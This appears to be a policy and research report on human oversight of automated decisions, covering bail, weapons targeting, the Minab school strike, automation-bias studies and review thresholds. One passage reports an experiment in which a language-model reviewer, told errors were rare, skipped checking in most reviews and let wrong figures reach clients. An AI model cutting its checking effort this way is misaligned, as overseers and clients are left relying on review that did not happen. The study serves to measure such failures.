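Even if an Italian version of the bail model that outperformed New York's judges were shown to judge more accurately than magistrates, a magistrate would still have to decide. One reason is that Italy's constitution makes judges subject only to the law, and a judge who had to follow a program would in effect be subject to its developer too.

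Article 15 is much less restrictive about how a case is prepared. The justice ministry regulates the use of AI to organise the courts, simplify judicial work and handle administrative tasks. Searching for precedents seems harmless enough, but a program that reduces 3,000 pages of testimony to ten has already selected which testimony to treat as important. A judge who reads only the ten pages is in much the same position as the benefits officer with the half-page summary. The article does not specify how much of the file the judge must read, or whether a judge may sign a judgment that software drafted. The preamble to the EU's AI Act is no more specific. It allows AI to support judges but calls for final decision-making to remain "a human-driven activity".

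### Force: judgment or control

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, has looser wording. Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive binds the American defence department, including the armed forces, but not the CIA or any ally, and the department can rewrite it.

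The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The armed forces may have such weapons if senior officials approve them before development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it for urgent military need.

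Many governments and campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase the British group Article 36 introduced into the debate in 2013. In a 2018 paper for the UN weapons talks, the United States argued that an operator may control every function of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgment, for example by reflexively pressing a button to approve whatever the system recommends. The United States also defended "appropriate" as a flexible word, arguing that no fixed level of judgment suits every situation.

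The choice between the phrases matters most for a weapon that finds its own targets. For example, a commander might launch a drone to circle over 50 square kilometres for six hours and attack any tank it recognises.

| Phrase | Does it permit the launch? |
|---|---|
| A human in the loop | Only if somebody approves each attack |
| Meaningful human control | Perhaps, if the commander can foresee what the drone will hit and somebody can call it off |
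| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Probably, if the commander had good grounds at launch to expect a lawful attack |

The American phrase works best for a ship under fire from 20 missiles at once, where nobody could approve each interception but the captain can sensibly decide when to switch the defences on. It is least suited to the drone's fifth hour, when the tanks may have left and refugees on tractors may have arrived. The commander did exercise judgment, but about a situation that may no longer exist. States that own or plan to buy such drones have an obvious reason to prefer "judgment", while those that expect to be attacked with them lose nothing by insisting on "control".

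Governments have used firmer language about nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using them. In Lima on November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A later president can replace the 2022 policy, and the Lima affirmation is a political statement with no means of verification.

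The two also differ in scope. The American policy also covers "informing" the decision, which matters because a president has only minutes to act on a warning. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. The Lima statement would not require anyone in Petrov's position, as long as a leader made the final choice. Governments could probably agree on this much because they had to give up so little. No leader is eager to delegate a nuclear launch, and a single decision of that kind does not create a backlog of cases for people to review.

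For other weapons, agreement has been much slower. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any one of the 128 members can block a proposal. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but the convention's review conference ended in Geneva on November 21 without one. Government experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had pushed for a binding treaty and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

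The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement" and stressed that a treaty is still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. The Red Cross committee wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to limit the rest. Such a ban would depend less on whether diplomats choose the word "judgment" or "control", because it would describe the weapons.

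### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Estimates of the death toll range from 157 to at least 168, and Bloomberg reported that 123 of the dead were children. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir.

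Maven combines satellite images, drone feeds and other intelligence, classifies targets and recommends weapons. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), it used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications for strikes. Maven is not an autonomous weapon, since people approved the targets and the missiles flew to the coordinates. Directive 3000.09 is about weapons, so it hardly applies to the software that helped choose the targets.

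The error was years old. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and a wall had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, recounts that an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a military facility.

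People disagree about how much of the blame belongs to AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who blame the analysts who built the target lists. Software that compared old and new satellite images might have caught the change, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison. Bloomberg's later account of an unpublished Pentagon inquiry, summarised in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, is consistent with this but adds that some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Officials also mentioned cuts to civilian-protection staff and the order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise targets.

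Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are right, the staff were relying on Maven for a check that Palantir did not consider its responsibility. Palantir has since built tools to look for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. Retired General David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision to strike the school, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also said a human makes the final decision, but did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

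Much remains unknown because the Pentagon has not released its findings. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target, but no public evidence shows that AI chose it independently, or that Claude ranked it or wrote a justification for attacking it. More than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether a human had verified the target and have received no public answer. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but its report is not binding.

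### A final decision every 86 seconds

A pace of 1,000 targets in 24 hours doesn't by itself prove that anyone rubber-stamped the list. One officer approving them in turn would have had about 86 seconds for each, but a large headquarters can share the work. Each of 25 officers working without breaks would have had 40 targets and 36 minutes per target. No published account gives the real number of officers or how long they spent, and analysts had reviewed many of the targets long before the war.

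Thirty-six minutes would have been plenty of time to find the school, which had its own website. But an officer who spent all of it on the targeting file would have seen only a correctly formatted entry listing the site as a military facility, perhaps with a legal justification. Someone with a search engine might have found the school in five minutes. An approver's access to sources outside the file matters at least as much as the time available.

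Checking targets properly takes longer. If fresh imagery and a search of public sources took two hours per target, 1,000 targets would need 2,000 hours of work, or 250 eight-hour shifts. A military that has kept its target list for decades can do that work before a war, but hardly on the first day. Speed may save lives when the target is a missile launcher about to fire. It is a weaker excuse for not checking a building that has stood in the same place for years, although waiting could have made the attack less of a surprise.

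At that pace, a final human decision amounts to an authorisation. The officer can decide whether a naval base is worth attacking and take responsibility for the choice, but has to trust that the building is still part of a naval base.

Applying the Platform Work Directive's wording to targeting would not have helped, because a human apparently did make the decision. A rule based on California's wording might have, since it would let only a competent person approve a target, by reviewing current images and public information about the site, and that person would have had to look at the playground. The rule would also have made it much harder to carry out 1,000 strikes in a day, which is probably why no military has adopted it.

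### "Humans must always retain control"

On November 30, 2026, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that nations must agree on the core principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". His concern went beyond individual decisions. AI companies now use AI to help build their next models, and the MP who raised the subject said this was happening "without humans in the loop", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The government's AI Security Institute had written to Burnham that it was highly uncertain how far this could go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement.

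Britain will lead the G20 in 2027 and wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four guardrails for it. Three are that developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should be able to check their work, and AI should serve the public good. The other, on control, is that AI should do what people want, and people should be able to "tell when it is going wrong and step in".

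That describes a human on the loop, which is much less control than the principle suggests. Burnham also spoke of human control "at every level" of AI development, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). This would slow the leading companies considerably if it means that a researcher must approve each change an AI system makes to its successor, but they could say they already comply if it means that somebody can halt a training run.

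President Donald Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. The G20 normally acts by consensus, so a compact may have to allow the easier reading if the United States is to sign it.

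## Whether human reviewers catch the system's mistakes

Laws that require human review are based on the assumption that reviewers remove more errors than they add. Whether they do depends on how often the system is wrong, how many of its errors reviewers notice, and how often they overrule it when it is right.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a system gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. A reviewer catches and corrects a share *d* of those errors, but also overturns a share *f* of the decisions that the system got right. The errors that remain are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer introduced:

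remaining error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Review therefore lowers the error rate only if e·d > (1 − e)·f. The table shows the results for 10,000 decisions when a reviewer catches half of the system's errors and wrongly overturns 2% of its correct decisions.

| System's error rate | Errors before review | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors left | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
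| 20% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 160 | 1,160 | 11.6% |
| 5% | 500 | 250 | 190 | 440 | 4.4% |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 198 | 248 | 2.5% |

The same reviewer, working equally well each time, improves the first two systems but makes the third about two and a half times worse. The break-even point is an error rate of about 3.8%.

If a system gets 1% of 10,000 decisions wrong, a reviewer who corrects all 100 errors but overturns 2% of the correct decisions creates 198 new errors. A reviewer who catches half of the errors reduces the total only if they overturn fewer than about 1 in 200 correct decisions. As systems improve, it therefore becomes more important that reviewers leave correct decisions alone. The AI Act requires that overseers be able to override a system, but that ability does not limit how often they overturn correct decisions.

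An officer who signs four hundred refusals a day without reading them neither adds nor removes errors, so *d* and *f* are both zero and the error rate is the same as the software's.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts all errors equally. Suppose that all 10,000 decisions are refusals of disability benefit. Each system error is then a wrongful refusal, and each error the reviewer adds is a payment to someone who wasn't entitled to it. At a 1% error rate, review prevents 50 wrongful refusals but adds 198 wrongful payments. An agency should still want the reviewer if it considers a wrongful refusal more than four times as bad as a wrongful payment. A refusal that would make a claimant lose her flat probably is that bad.

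The formula also leaves out what determines *d* and *f*, which depend partly on whether the officer has evidence the software lacked. An officer who knows only what the software knows can disagree with it on instinct, which will often be wrong. Ringing the employer would give the officer new evidence, and could catch most errors of the kind that lost the warehouse worker her benefit while overturning hardly any correct refusals.

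Measuring how often reviewers catch the system's mistakes requires knowing which decisions were wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that for many tasks the right answer is unknown or disputed. For example, whether a shortlist of job applicants is unfair depends on the definition of fairness used, and it is unclear whether an employer's reviewer has to accept the one that the system's provider chose. Measurement works best when the answer can be checked directly, as when a surgeon can look at a torn ligament.

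### Flight simulators and a child welfare hotline

Research on automation bias began in aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) compared people flying a simulator with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The volunteers were 80 students, half of whom had the computer, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better.

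Such aids can lead people into two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the aid did not report it, as when an officer never checks the warehouse worker's employment record because the software raised no doubt about it. In an error of commission, someone follows a wrong recommendation even though other evidence contradicts it, as when an officer refuses the worker because of her score even though the surgeon's letter is on the screen.

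Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, found that the aid modestly improved the students' performance on events where it made no error. They did worse with the aid only when it failed.

In a later experiment by Skitka and colleagues, two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss what the aid failed to report (errors of omission) and to follow it when it was wrong (errors of commission). Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission. The crew members worked together, so the experiment did not test the AI Act's rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric match.

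Evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. Staff on the county's child welfare hotline decide which families to investigate with help from a tool that scores reports of abuse or neglect. For a time, a technical fault gave the tool wrong inputs, and it displayed wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, compared these with the correct scores and found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

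The screeners knew what the caller had alleged and could look up the family's history, so they could check the score against other information. The students in the simulator also had other instruments, but no professional experience of reading them. The faulty scores were not randomly assigned, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment. But it comes from real decisions about children, while most of the evidence on reviewers comes from simulated decisions.

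### Forty clinicians and 200 knees

Bauer (2026), *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a crossover study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, sees this as the failure that the AI Act anticipates but cannot prevent, although the rest of the study's results suggest the opposite.

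Each clinician read the same 200 scans twice, at least two weeks apart, once with the AI's diagnosis on the screen and once without it. Surgery or a panel of three specialists established the right answer. The AI raised the clinicians' accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, reducing their errors from about 1,020 to 290 in 8,000 readings.

The 45.5% refers to 132 of those 290 errors, in which a clinician who had been right without the AI answered incorrectly after seeing its wrong diagnosis. In 833 other readings, a clinician who had been wrong without the AI answered correctly after seeing its correct diagnosis. Automation bias accounted for a large share of the errors partly because the AI had helped clinicians avoid so many of the others.

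The study's breakdown of its results also supplies the numbers for the formula.

| | Clinician's final answer right | Clinician's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (90.9% of readings) | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| AI wrong (9.1% of readings) | 6.1% | 3.0% |

The system's error rate *e* was 9.1%. The clinicians caught about 67% of its errors and wrongly changed about 0.7% of its correct answers, which lowered the error rate to 3.6%. Together, the clinicians and the AI did better than either did alone. The clinicians had some advantages over a busy benefits officer: they could see the patient's medical history as well as the scan, the researchers had shown them examples of the AI's mistakes, and the screen displayed the AI's confidence in each diagnosis.

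Clinicians still showed automation bias. When the AI was wrong, clinicians who had been right on their own switched to a wrong answer about a quarter of the time. Inconsistency in how people read the same scan twice explains little of this, since clinicians switched from right to wrong in fewer than 1 in 200 cases when the AI was right. None of the 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards thought the AI had misled them, so an agency will not find out whether its officers have this bias by asking them.

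### Breast screening

The best large-scale evidence for combining people with AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI support. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The software also helped radiologists detect suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without the software.

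Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload fell by 44%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez's (2026) review of AI and doctors' reasoning. In the final results, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

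Extra detections would mean less if other cancers were being missed, so the trial also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. It was designed to test whether AI support would raise their rate by more than 20%. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, and the upper end of the margin of error was an 18% increase.

MASAI compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't. It did not test the software alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the software. It also did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

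The trial may have succeeded partly because of its design. The software assigned a second radiologist to the mammograms most likely to show cancer, where a second reading could find the most. Applying the formula would lead to the same choice, because review helps most where errors are common.

ScreenTrustCAD, another screening study, hid the AI's results from the radiologists while they read the scans, which meant they could not defer to it. Any scan the AI flagged as suspicious went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this combination did better than the conventional method.

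### Wrong advice and missing advice

Radiologists do much worse when an experiment focuses on the AI's mistakes. Sánchez describes one in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

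These percentages directly measure *d*, since a reader who gives the right rating despite a wrong suggestion has caught the error. Expertise more than doubled the catch rate but left it below half. The rate in hospitals may well be different because, as Sánchez notes, the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers.

In another experiment, ten readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI failed to flag was 71% without its help and 39% with it, an example of the error of omission that Skitka described.

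Such findings are compatible with MASAI. Suppose that 100 women have cancer, and that radiologists alone would find 71 of the cancers. An AI flags 85 of the 100. With its help, the radiologists find 90% of the flagged cancers and 39% of the other 15, or about 82 in total. That is 11 more than they would find alone, but they find about five fewer among the 15 women whose cancers the AI missed. If those women tend to be of one age or ethnic group, the average improvement hides a harm to that group.

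Some of this deference may have little to do with machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether it came from an AI system or a human expert. An agency's officers might likewise be misled as easily by a colleague's wrong recommendation as by the software's.

### The better the system, the less people check

In the formula, *d* is a fixed property of the reviewer, but reviewers adjust their effort to what they expect to find. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

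Reviewers have a reason besides laziness to skip checks. If a check takes ten minutes and the system is almost never wrong, most checks waste time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reproduced this reasoning with a language model as the reviewer. When the prompt gave the drafts' error rate as 3% but the true rate was 30%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. When the prompt gave the true rate, the reviewer always looked something up and no wrong figure reached the client. An AI reviewer is poor evidence about human psychology, but the experiment does separate effort from ability, because the reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it.

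People are also worse at spotting things that seldom appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. The experiment could not test for this. An officer is more likely to miss a wrong refusal when such refusals come up once a month than when they come up ten times a day.

Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to disagree with the system. Sánchez discusses a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. They found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI in the three months after. The study did not assign patients at random, so the patients in the two periods may have differed. If the decline in skill is real, it is a problem for any law that relies on a person to take over when the system fails.

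### Language models

The newest trials test large language models. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to use either their usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. The doctors' median score on difficult written cases was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

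The doctors could therefore have gotten better answers from the model than their own, but they gained almost nothing from using it. They may have dismissed correct suggestions (a high *f*) or asked the model poor questions, but the trial did not measure which. A later trial of GPT-4 in decisions about patient care did find a modest improvement, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

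*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan that tested the opposite danger, that doctors would follow wrong advice. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% in the other group, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

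Since only half of the recommendations were faulty, the loss on those cases was presumably about twice as large. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of doctors in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. All of them had taken the course, so the trial cannot show how much worse untrained doctors would have done, but it does show that 20 hours of training doesn't guarantee that doctors will catch faulty advice.

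*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased answers wiped out much of the gain. This makes it hard for an agency to choose reviewers, because the people the system helps most are probably also the least able to tell when it is wrong.

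### Hiring and lending

In an unusually large experiment with professionals, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers would stop a biased system from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

First, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay or keep money that someone had lent them. The researchers trained models to predict who would do well. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose one person from each of 12 pairs of these participants, as if hiring or lending, and earned more if they chose well. About a third chose without AI, and another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this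 last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI, which was biased, as readily as the fair one. They had tended to favour women when deciding without AI, but discriminated against women and Italians when they used the generic AI. The fair AI removed the gender bias, but some nationality bias remained.

They often did not follow the AI, however. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, reports that even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They earned no more than the group without the AI, though most would have earned more by always following it.

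Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice even when it is good, and think it describes their results better than automation bias does. A biased system can still cause harm even when reviewers often ignore it. If it changes only one choice in ten, but always in favour of men, women lose jobs. A high override rate therefore does not prove that reviewers are correcting a system's bias.

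In the experiment, the professionals had little chance to show what they could add. They saw only six facts about each applicant, all of which the generic AI also had, and could not read a CV or ask a question. In interviews afterwards, participants said their value lay in judging a candidate's particular situation. The hotline screeners in Pennsylvania had information about the particular situation, which may have enabled them to resist the wrong scores.

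Professionals also ignored more advice than other people might. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants in a University of Washington experiment largely mirrored the AI's bias when choosing between job applicants.

### Adding up the experiments

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). Here *g* is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

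The averages depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI did, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). This fits the formula, because people who are worse at a task than the system have few errors to catch and many correct answers they could wrongly change. Combinations also tended to do better than the best of the two at creating content but worse at making decisions, which is what laws on human review cover.

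*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss vanished when Vaccaro and co-authors counted only studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that people were learning to work with AI. Later results do not support this. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated successor to their analysis that keeps adding new studies, included 1,955 results by October 2026. People with AI still did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.35). This loss is slightly larger than in 2024, though the margins of error are also consistent with no change. In medicine, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform the AI alone, according to Medical Economics.

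Only 171 of the 1,955 results in *AutoAnalysis* come from studies that also tested the AI by itself. Most research therefore compares people who have AI with people who don't, which is the right comparison for a hospital deciding whether to buy a system. A lawmaker deciding whether to require a human reviewer needs to know how the system would perform without one.

The results also vary widely, and about 94% of the variation in the comparison with the better of the two reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular agency. It would be a mistake to cite −0.35 to abolish review of disability claims, or to cite MASAI to defend it.

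### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green turns this kind of evidence against the rules themselves. He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee governments' algorithms. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. These policies let agencies use risky algorithms on condition that people oversee them.
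2. People are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them.
3. So the condition leaves the risk in place while making the algorithm look safe enough to adopt.
4. When it causes harm, the agency and the vendor can point to the person who was supposed to prevent it.
5. So oversight policies can do more harm than having no such policy.

Wilson and colleagues quote him as calling people's ability to oversee algorithms "an uninterrogated assumption". The third step of the argument is that relying on human review can lead an agency to adopt a system that makes more mistakes than its officials did. Suppose that officials working alone get 12% of claims wrong, and a new system gets 20% wrong. No agency would knowingly accept that increase, but it buys the system because it expects reviewers to catch most of the errors. If they catch only a tenth of them, claimants face an error rate of at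 least 18%.

It is hard to establish how often agencies reason this way, but one medical case shows that a bad system can stay in use for a long time even when professionals see its output. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. Researchers then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez observes that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge a system's accuracy across a whole population.

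Green proposes replacing human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show with evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then be able to review this justification, and a democratic process would have to approve it before the agency could adopt the system.

Under this proposal, the warehouse worker's agency could no longer satisfy the rules just by having an officer sign off on each decision. It might test officers on past claims whose correct outcomes it had since established, with and without the software, and publish how many errors they caught and how many correct decisions they wrongly changed. If the officers caught 5% of the errors, the agency would have to change how they work, improve the system or stop using it.

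### Replies to Green

One could object that his second premise is too sweeping, since the clinicians with the knee scans caught two-thirds of the AI's errors and the hotline screeners noticed that something was wrong with the scores. This evidence weakens his general pessimism but barely affects his proposal, because oversight that works would pass the test. If anything, such varied results strengthen the case for testing each arrangement separately.

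A more practical objection is that accurate systems make too few errors to test reviewers easily. If a system is wrong in 1% of cases, a trial with 1,000 claims contains about ten errors. If officers catch five of them, the true catch rate could be from about 19% to 81%. The agency could plant more errors, but *Counting the Bandages* warns that planted errors can make reviewers look better than they are. The agency would probably need a much larger trial, which a national benefits system could afford but a small town could not.

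Even a good test result may not last. Bauer argues that reviewers' capacity for oversight doesn't show in the system's output and decays when the system works well. A regulator can see that an agency has appointed and trained someone, but not whether that person could still catch an error. If this is right, democratic approval before launch would gradually lose its value, and the agency would have to repeat the test every year or two. Bauer would put more weight on contracts under which providers pay when oversight fails. Such contracts give providers a reason to keep reviewers competent, though they do little for a claimant who never discovers the error.

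Critics can also object that Green demands proof only from automated systems. The New York judges whom Kleinberg and co-authors studied never had to show that they could predict which defendants would return to court. If an agency's existing process is bad, it keeps harming people while the agency gathers evidence for a better one. Green could answer that an agency with a bad process should easily be able to show that a system would improve on it, as long as the agency measures both.

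Others argue that accuracy alone should not decide whether humans stay involved. *Better together*, on the AI Act, calls human involvement "a normative and political choice" that societies may deliberately keep even if machines become able to do the overseeing. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, add that oversight can promote dignity, legitimacy and accountability, and that people trust a system more if they know a human is involved.

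The point about trust supports Green's argument more than his critics'. If people trust a system because of a reviewer who rarely catches mistakes, they have the false sense of security that Green describes. Dignity and accountability are better reasons for human review, and a low catch rate does not refute them, but an agency that relies on them still needs another way to catch errors like the namesake's employment record.

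## How the duties shape systems and jobs

A benefits agency required to provide "meaningful" or "effective" human control must turn those words into thresholds, screens, job descriptions and staffing levels. The laws give it little help. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, found that the AI Act offers providers limited operational guidance, and worked with an Italian bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 into questions for the designers of a hiring system. The agency's choices also depend on one another. If it sends fewer claims to its officers, it can give them more time for each.

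### Which cases go to a person

Many systems give each result a confidence score, an estimate of the probability that it is right. An agency can set a threshold, let the system settle claims that score above it and send the rest to officers, an approach researchers call deferral.

Suppose the agency's software gets 700 of 10,000 claims wrong. Its confidence is at least 95% for 7,000 claims, which include 140 of the errors; between 80% and 95% for 2,000 claims, which include 240; and below 80% for the other 1,000, which include 320. Of the results they review, officers correct half of the wrong ones and mistakenly change 2% of the correct ones.

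| Officers review | Claims reviewed | System errors among them | Errors left in all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| Claims below 80% confidence | 1,000 | 320 | 554 |
| Claims below 95% confidence | 3,000 | 560 | 469 |
| Every claim | 10,000 | 700 | 536 |

With a threshold of 95%, officers read less than a third of the claims and leave fewer errors than if they read them all. If they also read the 7,000 high-confidence claims, they would correct 70 errors but add about 137. The table probably underestimates the errors left by full review, because officers with 10,000 claims to read would have less time for each.

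Deferral depends on the software's confidence being a good guide to its errors. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), a study of software that marks out regions of an image, the most efficient policy cut errors by about 4.6% for each 1% of the output it deferred. Deferral was less efficient in *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), a study of software that inspects industrial surfaces. A 90% confidence threshold sent 237 of 270 test images to a person, who would have found only two errors, both among the 14 images with confidence below 60%. Nearly all of the reviewer's work would have been wasted, because the software had classified the other 223 images correctly even though its confidence in them averaged only 80%.

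The best threshold also depends on what a mistake costs. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a simple rule, under which a person should review a result if

q < 1 − r − c/L

Here q is the probability that the result is right, r is the probability that it is still wrong after review, c is the cost of the review and L is the loss from an error. Suppose a review costs €40 and leaves 4% of results wrong. If a wrongful refusal does €4,000 of harm, officers should review refusals that are less than 95% likely to be right. If a wrongful payment costs €400, the threshold for payments is 86%. If hurried officers leave 15% of results wrong, the threshold for refusals falls to 84%, because a less accurate review is worth its cost only when the software is less reliable.

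An agency therefore can't choose a threshold without measuring how well its officers perform. For this reason, *READY or Not* (2026) evaluates human review as part of the system. The rule also assumes that r is the same for every claim, but officers may do worst on the claims that are hard for the software.

Deferral could have made things worse for the warehouse worker. The software had found a payroll record showing her in full-time work, which looks like a clear reason to refuse, so it might have given the refusal a confidence of 98%. Her claim would then have been one of the 140 confident errors, and no officer would have seen it.

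The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) against assuming that systems will refer unusual cases to people, because designers have to build that in. Its example is a welfare system that alerts an officer when income records conflict with what the claimant declared. Such a rule would have caught the worker's case regardless of the system's confidence, because she had told the agency that she stopped work when she was injured.

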